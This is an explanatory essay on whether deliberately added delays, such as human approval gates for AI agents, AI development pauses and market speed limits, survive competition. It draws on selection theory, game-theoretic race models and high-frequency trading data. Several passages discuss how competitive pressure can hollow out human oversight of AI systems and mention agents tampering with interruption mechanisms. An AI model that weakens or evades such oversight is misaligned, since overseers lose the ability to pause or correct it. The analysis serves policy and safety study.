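# Do deliberate delays survive when speed gives a competitive advantage?

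## What is a deliberate delay, and why might competition remove it?

A deliberate delay is a wait that someone adds on purpose between a decision and its execution. Usually it gives a person or a second system time to check the decision, or gives whoever made it time to reconsider. Some delays are instead meant to reduce the advantage of the fastest participants, as when a stock exchange holds every incoming order for a fraction of a second. Deliberate delays exist in financial markets, in the command of weapons and in software that acts on its own. In each, a rival may gain something by not waiting, and economists, soldiers and AI researchers have all considered whether the delays can last under that pressure.

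Latency is the time between an event and a system's response to it. Every system has some, because signals take time to travel and computers take time to calculate. Engineers usually try to reduce it. A deliberate delay is extra latency that people add by choice and can later remove.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) gives a simple example of a deliberate delay in a research system of the same name, where a person supervises AI agents. The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Scrolling down a page is never irreversible, so the agent does it without asking. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the agent waits for the user to approve or refuse. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a separate language model judges whether the user needs to see the action first. The agent waits only when a mistake would be hard to undo, which limits the time lost.

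A deliberate delay gives people a chance to intervene before an AI agent acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "interruptibility" among its principles for AI agents, meaning that human operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with their means of doing so. An agent that finishes before anyone can read its proposal is not interruptible in any useful sense, even if it has a stop button. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes approval gates for irreversible actions as a pragmatic control, but says they raise costs and make the system less responsive.

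Whether competitors must also wait matters as much as the length of the wait. If one bank holds large transfers for an hour while its rivals send theirs at once, the delay is unilateral. If a regulator requires every bank to do the same, the delay is coordinated. A market rule, a law or a treaty can coordinate a delay. Both delays last an hour, but only the bank acting alone risks losing customers to a faster competitor.

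### Three ways that speed pays

People talk about "being faster" as if it were one advantage. It is at least three, and a delay does different damage to each.

One kind of speed advantage comes from being first to a single prize. When two traders notice the same out-of-date price, only the first to act gets the trade. Even a tiny lead is enough, which is why high-frequency trading firms pay to be microseconds faster. A trader who delays by more than their lead over the rival loses the whole prize, and delaying ten times longer loses them nothing more.

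Speed also lets a side act more often than its rival. A side that completes two rounds of decisions while its opponent completes one can change the situation before the opponent responds. Military writers know this idea through John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). How much a delay reduces this advantage depends on its length relative to the cycle. Adding one second to a ten-second cycle means about 9% fewer cycles, while adding it to a day-long cycle would make no noticeable difference.

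The last advantage is handling more cases at the same cost. An insurer whose software settles claims without a human reader may win business through lower prices, even if its customers do not care whether the answer takes a second or a day. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) stress this advantage in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that AI systems work without fatigue, that firms can copy them for the cost of computing, and that investors have reason to fund the operations that scale most easily. Human review of every case would remove most of this advantage because reviewers are expensive, while a cooling-off hour without a reviewer would barely reduce it.

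### The selection argument

Suppose some firms wait, others do not, and waiting loses business. The faster firms earn more, reinvest more and grow, while the slower ones shrink or copy their rivals. Eventually the delay disappears. This can happen even if every manager in the industry would have preferred that everyone wait.

The general form of this argument comes from the economist Armen Alchian. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that many predictions don't need the usual assumption that firms maximise profits. Under uncertainty, no firm can know which action will maximise its profits, but competition still removes firms that make losses and leaves the profitable ones, whatever their managers intended. In Alchian's illustration, travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. Soon only the travellers on that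 road are still moving, and an onlooker might well think they chose it wisely. Imitation speeds up this process, because struggling firms copy whatever the successful ones seem to have in common.

Alchian also stressed that "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." A one-minute deliberate delay therefore puts a firm at a disadvantage if its rivals wait only a second, but the delay can survive if they all wait a minute.

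The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) applies the same reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He uses three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin, none of which depends on genes. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and different variants must spread at different rates. For delays, this means that some actors wait and others do not, actors tend to keep or pass on their rule about waiting, and waiting affects how fast they grow. The argument fails if any of these conditions is missing. A coordinated delay removes the first, because there is no variation to select from while everybody waits equally long. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could prevent selection in this way, but thinks it would have to be global and on an unprecedented scale.

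Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that keep strict human oversight would probably fall well behind those willing to cede control to AI systems, perhaps to the point of being uncompetitive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that reliance on AI would be hard to reverse, because once AI-run operations set the pace, a rival needs more AI just to keep up. These are forecasts, and they rest more on reasoning about competitive selection than on data about firms that waited and failed.

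### Winter's objection

The economist Sidney Winter's doctoral dissertation mainly challenged Milton Friedman's 1953 claim that selection lets economists treat surviving firms as if they maximised profits. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* notes that Alchian had claimed only that survivors do better than their rivals. In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, Winter (1964) modelled an industry to see when selection would leave only the best firms. Half a century later, in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) wrote that Friedman's conclusion had turned out to depend on several assumptions that Friedman never mentioned.

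Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, describes how Winter separated a firm's rule from the action it produces on a given day. In Winter's model, profitable firms grow, loss-making firms shrink, and firms that exactly break even stay the same size. When the industry settles, several kinds of firm may be breaking even, including some whose rule gives the right action at current prices but would serve them badly in other conditions. Only a large and lasting change in conditions would remove these firms. Outside that settled state, an inferior type of firm can dominate an industry if enough of them keep entering it, and the growth of the winners can change prices until their way of doing business is no longer the most profitable.

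No simple rule predicts which delays survive. A pointless delay can last for years where waiting doesn't put a firm at a disadvantage, and a valuable one can disappear when reckless firms keep entering the market, even if most of them later fail. If fast firms take over and their errors accumulate, customers may start paying for care. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI. Hospitals have to answer to patients and banks to regulators, so they can use an AI system only as fast as they can defend its decisions. A supplier that can show who checked the system, who could have stopped it and who is responsible for the outcome would then sell first. According to the paper, this depends on buyers, insurers and owners asking for that evidence. If they don't, the first company to pay for such governance gets nothing in return, and only the law can hold its competitors to the same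 standard.

Later theory has made the selection argument more precise, but it does not support the strong version. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, studied firms that can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. In this model, profit-maximising firms drive out the others if all owners are equally patient. If they are not, survival depends on one plus the rate of return, multiplied by the weight that the owner gives to next year's income relative to this year's. For example, a fast firm that returns 10% a year to an owner with a weight of 0.90 has a product of 0.99, while a slower firm that returns 6% to an owner with a weight of 0.95 has a product of 1.007. If those figures persisted, the slower firm would outlast the faster one, so a delay that lowers returns can survive if the firm's owner is patient enough.

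However, Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that when firms have enough market power to affect each other, a firm may improve its relative chances of survival by giving up profit, if doing so hurts its rivals more. A firm might therefore drop a profitable delay because the resulting race would hurt its competitors more.

### When outsiders pay for the error

Competition selects firms based on their own gains and losses, but other people may bear much of the harm from a firm's mistake. The example below uses invented numbers to show how much this matters.

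Suppose a review prevents an error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions and costs 500. If the firm bears the whole cost, the review saves it an average of 0.5 per decision. Waiting for the review loses 0.2 per decision in sales, so the firm gains 0.3 overall. But if 80% of the error's cost falls on outsiders, such as customers with no claim against the firm, the review saves the firm only 0.1 per decision. After the lost sales, the firm is 0.1 worse off per decision.

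| Situation | Firm's saving per decision | Sales lost per decision | Net gain to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm bears the whole cost; rivals do not wait | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Outsiders bear 80%; rivals do not wait | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Outsiders bear 80%; rivals wait too | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |

The review prevents the same amount of harm in every row. The last row assumes that all the lost sales had gone to faster rivals. If some customers give up instead of waiting, a coordinated delay recovers fewer of those sales. If rivals don't have to delay, a firm that does breaks even when outsiders bear 60% of the cost of the harm. Laws that make firms pay for more of the damage can therefore make it worthwhile for a firm to delay alone, without requiring any firm to do so.

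A regulator could also limit the pace directly. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models firms that develop a dangerous and irreversible technology and take more risk than society would like. Waiting has an extra value in this model because people learn about the danger in the meantime and can still decide to stop. Speed limits that adapt over time work even when the regulator does not know how the firm learns or what it wants. The paper leaves open where to set the limits, who should decide and how to enforce them.

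### Errors that take years to appear

Even a firm that would bear all the losses from its errors may drop a delay that is worth keeping. A firm that makes 10,000 decisions a day, with one error per 1,000, will see about ten errors daily and quickly learn what review is worth. It can't learn about rare disasters this way. If a disaster has a 5% chance of occurring each year, the chance that it doesn't occur in five years is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Out of ten firms that take this risk independently, seven or eight should get through the five years unharmed, with higher sales than a careful rival and no visible reason to regret dropping the delay. A faster firm may therefore win the market before its risk becomes visible.

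Alchian observed that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than the careful. Imitators make this worse by copying the lucky. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which performance is a mixture of skill and luck. When luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme, selection can favour the less skilled firms.

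Something similar can happen inside a single company. In a scenario Hendrycks sketches, human overseers check an AI's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the company removes the oversight for efficiency. Five years without a correction are weak evidence for removing it. A manager who initially thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 5% or zero should still put the chance that it is 5% at about 44% after those five years.

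### Three senses of "survive"

Saying that a delay survives competition can mean that the slower actor stays in business, that the rule imposing the delay stays in force, or that the delay still allows real checking. One of the first two can happen without the other, since a company can save itself by scrapping its review, or keep the rule until it goes bankrupt.

The hardest case to spot is a company that prospers and keeps its rule but has stopped checking. A reviewer who receives 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each, and if the volume doubles, that time halves without any change to the wording of the rule. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, found that ethical oversight of AI development weakened in a related way. Companies publicly committed to responsible AI, but under competitive pressure timelines shortened, concerns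 became harder to escalate, and overseers lost authority over deployment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes a fictional scenario of where this might lead, in which corporate "human in the loop" policies become empty metrics once they threaten competitiveness.

Each sense of "survive" needs its own evidence. Accounts and market share show whether the actor is still in business, and the rulebook shows whether the rule is in force. Evidence of real checking has to cover how long reviewers spend on a case compared with how long it needs, how often they refuse, and whether a refusal stops anything.

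## When do game-theoretic models let rivals stay slow together?

The selection argument works even if firms never think about their rivals, but they usually do. A bank that holds large transfers for an hour knows that other banks could send theirs at once, and those banks know that it could stop waiting too. Game theory studies choices in which each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do.

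### Two games about speed

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose between staying slow (keeping a deliberate delay) and going fast. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's, using invented numbers. The first game is the prisoner's dilemma.

| | B stays slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays slow** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A goes fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 5 by going fast and 3 by waiting. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by waiting. A does better by going fast whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 1, when they could each have had 3 by waiting. Trust doesn't help, because A would go fast even if it were certain that B would wait.

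The stag hunt has different payoffs.

| | B stays slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays slow** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A goes fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. In this game, A wants to stay slow if B does. If A thinks that B will stay slow with probability p, staying slow is worth 4p on average, and going fast is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Staying slow is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, that is, when p is at least two-thirds. A player who is only 60% sure that its rival will stay slow should therefore go fast, even though both players would most prefer that both stay slow.

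It's hard to tell from the outside which game rivals are playing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange to suggest that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. These statements fit both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, because players in either game prefer a joint pause to a race. The games differ in whether a lab would also stop if it knew that its rivals had stopped and that nobody could check whether it had.

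### Restraint in a repeated game

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, rivals who meet repeatedly have a reason to stay slow, because they can punish each other for speeding up. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, both stay slow until one speeds up, and then both go fast forever. The payoff to each is R = 3 when both are slow and P = 1 when both are fast, while the temptation payoff for going fast alone is T = 5.

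The discount factor, δ, is the weight that a player gives to the next round compared with this one. It covers both impatience and the chance that there is no next round. A player who stays slow forever gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who cheats gets T once and then P in every later round, a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

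With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

This assumes that the rival notices the cheating at once. If it takes k rounds to notice, the cheater collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.5. So δ must be at least 0.84 if noticing takes four rounds, and about 0.94 if it takes twelve.

Whether 0.84 is demanding depends on how long a round lasts. If a round is a month, a firm meets the condition as long as it values profits a year away at least an eighth as much as today's, and most firms are far more patient than that. If a round is a year, rivals take four years to notice cheating, and a firm that might not exist in five years has good reason to cheat.

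The grim trigger also has weaknesses that the formula leaves out. Going fast forever is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone, so repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mistakes can also end cooperation. If there is a 5% chance in each round that somebody wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, cooperation has only about a 36% chance of lasting twenty rounds.

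### When the first strike ends the game

A victim can punish its rival only if it can still act in a later round. A state that destroys its enemy's forces, or a company that takes a whole market for good, never faces the payoff P. In the formula, this is like letting k grow without limit, so δ^k shrinks towards zero and no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

If a successful first strike ends the game with a single prize, restraint can still be worthwhile, but only because peace itself is valuable. When each round of mutual restraint is worth R = 3 and the discount factor is δ = 0.9, staying slow forever is worth 30, so a rival would strike for a prize of 40 but not for 20. A threat of retaliation changes this comparison only if the victim can survive to carry it out.

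### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Even rivals who prefer peace to a successful first strike may attack out of fear. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out when this happens. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war that neither wants. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) introduces the problem with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

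In Schelling's game, peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack 0. A surprise attack gives the attacker h and costs the victim h. Each side also has some known probability, P, of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness, an accident or a misjudgment. (This P has nothing to do with the punishment payoff above.) If the rival means to hold back, then:

- waiting is worth (1 − P) − Ph, because the rival may attack anyway;
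- attacking is worth (1 − P)h, because the surprise fails if the rival attacks at the same time.

Waiting is better when P < 1 − h, where P is the chance of an irrational attack and h is the value of a successful surprise as a fraction of the value of peace. The sides can tolerate up to a 50% chance of an irrational attack if a successful surprise is worth half as much as peace, but only 10% if it is worth 90% as much.

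When calm players know these numbers, worrying about each other's fears doesn't turn a small chance of attack into a larger one, contrary to what Schelling had expected. Both hold back below the limit because each can see that the other has no reason to strike. If either side is above the limit, both attack at once.

The spiral also occurs when the sides rely on imperfect warning systems. A system can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A side that grows more afraid will respond to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival sees the greater danger and does the same. A deliberate delay between warning and response would interrupt this process, but a frightened side has the strongest motive to shorten the delay. The same pressure is present in the re-alerting race that some fear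 between nuclear states.

Schelling also found a case where a side gains by weakening itself. Suppose h is 0.5 and the rival has a 60% chance of attacking irrationally. Attacking first is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, while waiting is worth 0.4 − 0.3, or 0.1. So the first side attacks, the rival expects this and attacks too, and both get 0. If the first side visibly gives up its ability to attack by surprise, attacking is worth nothing to it and waiting is still worth 0.1. The rival no longer needs to strike in self-defence, and both are better off. In this example, giving up surprise stops helping once the chance of an irrational attack passes two-thirds. A unilateral delay before one's own attack could work in the same way, provided the rival can see it and it doesn't also slow down defence.

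### The security dilemma

Most measures that make a state faster at defending itself also make it faster at attacking. The best-known account of the general problem is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), which defines the dilemma as a situation in which many of the means a state uses to increase its own security reduce the security of others. Two states that only want to keep what they have can therefore frighten each other into an arms race.

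Jervis argues that the strongest force behind the dilemma is what a state loses if it cooperates and its rival doesn't. In the stag hunt above, a player caught waiting gets 0. If that payoff were 1, the player would need to be only half sure that its rival would wait, instead of two-thirds sure. Jervis adds that a state that can survive being cheated can see what its rival does before it acts. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could let an aggressor show its intentions before responding, because it was an island. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would already have been in grave danger by then.

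The danger depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether rivals can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. It is greatest when attack is easier and the weapons look the same, because both sides then have reason to arm quickly and strike first. It is lowest when defence is easier and the weapons look different, because a state can then protect itself without alarming others.

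Beliefs about the advantage of moving first matter as much as the advantage itself. In 1914 European leaders thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation, so nobody wanted to wait. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns strongly favoured defence. Jervis argues that if both sides had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. War might still have come, but without the pressure to move first.

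Jervis suggests inspections and dividing one large exchange into many small ones. A side then gains little from each betrayal compared with the value of continued cooperation, so restraint can hold at a lower discount factor. The argument assumes that both sides want to keep the status quo. If one is an aggressor, reassurance can help the aggressor, as British policy towards Hitler did.

### Racing to the precipice

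AI developers may face a version of the first-strike problem if the first powerful system gives its owner a decisive advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the system works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

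In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. The cut also adds a risk of disaster, which matters only if the team wins, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with μ, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

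The table shows the risk of disaster that the model's formulas give when e is 1 and μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Every team's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

In this model, teams usually take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing about capabilities has no such reason. But when enmity is low and μ is small, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

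Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners in this case and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With μ at 1, capability matters less and extra teams raise the risk, as they usually do, from 56% with two teams to 72% with five.

These results assume a single race with one winner, in which teams cannot respond to what others do. They also depend heavily on enmity, e. When five teams have no information, halving e cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many development rounds, in which unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of safety, but only they bear the risk. If a disaster also destroyed the work of careful rivals, being careful would be less of an advantage.

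### What a shared disaster changes

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma in which safety falls to the minimum. Each state's payoff is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. Safety work slows capability growth, so a state that pauses alone loses ground. But even without rivalry (ψ = 0), each state would minimise safety work to maximise its own capability, because the payoff includes no loss from a disaster. Adding such a loss can change the conclusion. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could even lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

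In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out how large the danger has to be for two rival firms to stay slow together. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, choosing anything from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises.

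Consider an example where α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and the rate of disaster is constant whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profit growth rate rises by (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5. If only one firm races, its profit growth rate rises by (1 − g)α = 1. These two values are the thresholds between the possible outcomes.

When the disaster rate is below 0.5, firms benefit from racing even if both do it, and they can't sustain a joint slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, both would rather slow down together for safety, but each should race if its rival will, so either joint racing or a joint slowdown can last. Above 1, joint racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival races. A unilateral delay can therefore survive in this model only when the danger to the firm itself is very high.

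In the middle range, the firms can use the grim trigger from the repeated game, in which each keeps pace with safety research but races forever if the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the disaster rate never exceeds the upper cutoff, this works if and only if both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so at a disaster rate of 0.4 they would race however much this harmed everyone else. If safety research starts far behind, the leader also keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting.

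### How quickly rivals must notice

AI companies often have internal models that outsiders can't see, so a firm can speed up long before its rival finds out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version of its model in which capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time until deployment. With the numbers above and a disaster rate of 0.9, by the paper's formula, the firms can stay slow together if this lag is at most about 0.61, where one unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. At a rate of 0.6, the firms have less to fear from a disaster, and the maximum lag falls to about 0.09. At a rate of 1 or more, they can stay slow with any lag, because neither firm wants to race anyway.

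In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a firm that stops can never start again. The danger comes only from developing the technology, so both firms keep earning from what they have already built. Competition still makes them develop it further than they otherwise would. In one example, the firms share a prize, and the disaster rate starts at 0.2 and grows over time. They stop at a technology level of about 1.0 if their shares don't depend on relative technology, but the limit can rise to about 3.5 if the shares do.

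That limit holds when each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped. If detection is too slow, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and a disaster is certain. Stopping first is unattractive because the rival keeps advancing until it finds out, and the firm that stopped can't restart to punish it. Fast enough detection solves this problem, but a smaller improvement can make things worse. When each firm only partly trusts the other to be rational, quicker detection means it loses less by letting the rival stop first. Both may then wait, when before they would have stopped at once.

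Information is dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice* because the teams choose only once, so seeing a close rival only leads them to take more risk. Firms that can respond to each other also use information to reward restraint, but monitoring is useful only if they still have time to act on what they learn.

### An agreement that expires

An agreement has to make cheating unattractive and also be worth joining. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model of two blocs to compare possible agreements. The most stable one gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race. As an invented example, suppose winning is worth 100 and the agreement prevents a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would bring a loss of 300. Honouring the agreement is then worth 15, so defecting isn't worthwhile if it raises the chance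 of winning by 10 percentage points, a gain of 10, but is if it raises it by 20 points, a gain of 20.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds the cost of monitoring. In its model, two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to pause AI development. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, but only 1.0 if it is caught in time. Cheating is no better than complying if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%, because the expected payoff from cheating is then at most 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by complying instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0).

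At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. Enough monitoring to deter this costs each country about 0.86, so both agree. But the world's computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later would run faster. One started after two years would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Monitoring would then have to detect cheating much sooner, raising its cost to 1.80, which neither country would accept. The agreement stops being acceptable to both countries after 18.9 months, even though neither has visibly advanced.

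| Change to the example | Last month in which both would still agree |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

A closer rivalry therefore makes agreement harder. If the two countries are equally capable, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately. They can still agree if a small lead isn't decisive. When a decisive advantage requires a 12-month lead, the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

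Gan assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Without that assumption, the follower has much less reason to cheat, because in the example the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced level first. The leader's threat to restart if the follower cheats also has to be believable. When Gan puts the scenario's risks into the game, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the agreement works only from about month 6 to month 10.

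### When only the leader slows

In the same scenario, a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces risk almost as much as a joint pause. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses and continues its safety research, and 27% if both pause. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, so it slows down when the leader pauses. After 12 months, however, the follower overtakes the leader, and only a joint pause can safely continue.

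The leader can also reduce the global risk by slowing down without stopping. If it cuts capability research from 50% to 5% of its computing power and raises safety research from 5% to 25%, the risk falls from 80% to 41%. But some rules that slow only the leader increase the risk. Slowing the leader whenever its monthly risk gets too high raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and requiring researchers to use older AI models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late in the race, when the systems are most dangerous, and let a careless follower catch up.

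All of these figures come from a scenario with chosen inputs, and they depend most on the assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced level ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to defend against the other's. If each country's programme instead remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself, the chance of catastrophe with a joint 24-month pause rises from 7% to 79%.

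## Why do trading firms race for microseconds, and can one of them opt out?

In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell within millionths of a second. Firms race to trade at prices that somebody has offered and hasn't yet had time to change. Game theorists usually have to assume the payoffs in a race, but economists can measure them here because an exchange can record every message it receives.

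### One trade, step by step

A market maker is a firm that offers to buy and sell the same security throughout the day. Its offers, called quotes, stay at the exchange until somebody accepts them or the firm cancels them. The firm makes money from the bid-ask spread, which is the gap between its buying price and its selling price.

Suppose that a fund tracking an American share index is worth $100.00 a share. A market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at $99.99 and to sell 1,000 at $100.01. An investor who buys all 1,000 pays one cent more than each is worth, so the market maker earns $10. Then index futures jump in Chicago:

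1. The fund is now worth $100.10 a share, but the market maker's quote, at an exchange near New York, still offers it at $100.01.
2. The market maker's computer receives the new futures price and sends a message to cancel the quote.
3. Other firms' computers receive the same price and send orders to buy at $100.01.
4. The exchange processes these messages one at a time. If the cancellation comes first, the market maker loses nothing. If a buy order comes first, the buyer gains 9 cents a share, or $90, and the market maker loses $90.

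This is latency arbitrage, which traders also call sniping. One snipe wipes out the income from nine ordinary trades. Every firm in the race receives the same futures price, so the winner has no secret information. Even if their equipment were identical, one message would still arrive first.

The same thing happens when a share trades on several exchanges and its price changes on one of them. Information takes 185 to 341 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026).

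### Why every firm buys speed

Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), modelled this contest. In their model, N equally fast firms trade a security whose value everyone can observe. One firm quotes, and the others wait to snipe it. Investors arrive *a* times an hour, and each pays *h*, which is half the spread. The value jumps *j* times an hour, and each successful snipe costs the quoting firm *L* on average, which is the size of the jump minus *h*. (Jumps smaller than *h* aren't worth sniping and count as zero.)

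When the value jumps, all N firms react at once, and each has a 1/N chance of being first. Before paying for speed, their hourly profits are:

- for the firm that quotes, *ah* − *jL*(N − 1)/N;
- for each sniper, *jL*/N.

Firms can switch roles, so these profits have to be equal. If quoting paid more, a sniper would offer investors a slightly better price and take over. If it paid less, nobody would quote at that spread. Setting the two equal gives

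*ah* = *jL*.

The spread therefore settles where the quoting firm's income from investors equals what it would lose if snipers hit it at every price jump, so investors pay for the race through the spread even though they aren't in it.

In the example, suppose investors trade 1,000 shares 90 times an hour, and the value jumps by 10 cents ten times an hour. With *h* at one cent, investors pay 90 × $10, or $900 an hour, and the jumps are worth 10 × $90, also $900. If five firms compete, each sniper has a one-in-five chance of winning each race and earns an average of $180 an hour. The quoting firm receives $900 from investors, loses four-fifths of the races, costing it $720, and also keeps $180.

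Now suppose that the fastest equipment costs $100 an hour. The table gives one firm's hourly profit.

| | The other four stay slow | The other four buy speed |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm stays slow** | $180 | $0 |
| **This firm buys speed** | $800 | $80 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so all five buy speed and earn $80 each, when they could each have earned $180 by staying slow. These firms meet repeatedly and would quickly notice if one of them broke an agreement to stay slow, because the others would start losing every race. But they would also have to keep outsiders from buying speed, because an outsider who bought it while the five stayed slow would earn $800 an hour.

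Even without such an agreement, a profit of $80 attracts new firms. They keep entering until there are nine, each earning $100 and spending $100 on equipment, so all the money that investors pay through the spread goes toward speed.

The firms' reaction time doesn't appear in *ah* = *jL*, so if everyone becomes twice as fast, the spread and the prize stay the same. The same is true if the exchange delays every message, including cancellations, by the same amount. A coordinated delay therefore has to do more than slow everyone down. Cramton and colleagues propose batch auctions, held for example every tenth of a second, so that firms compete on price rather than speed.

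### Shorter opportunities, same profit

Cramton and colleagues tested these ideas on two products that follow the S&P 500 share index, a futures contract in Chicago and a fund that trades near New York. Over several minutes, the two prices move almost identically. Over a millisecond (a thousandth of a second), they are almost uncorrelated, so one of them is often briefly out of date.

Between 2005 and 2011, the median length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7. The median profit per opportunity barely changed, and the number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility. During those years, one company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13. A firm that reacted in 50 milliseconds could catch the typical opportunity in 2005 but would have missed it in 2011. Alchian's point that the relatively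 fastest win applies especially strongly here.

Cramton and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. It's hard to extend that estimate to the whole market, because researchers can calculate the profit only for opportunities they already know to look for.

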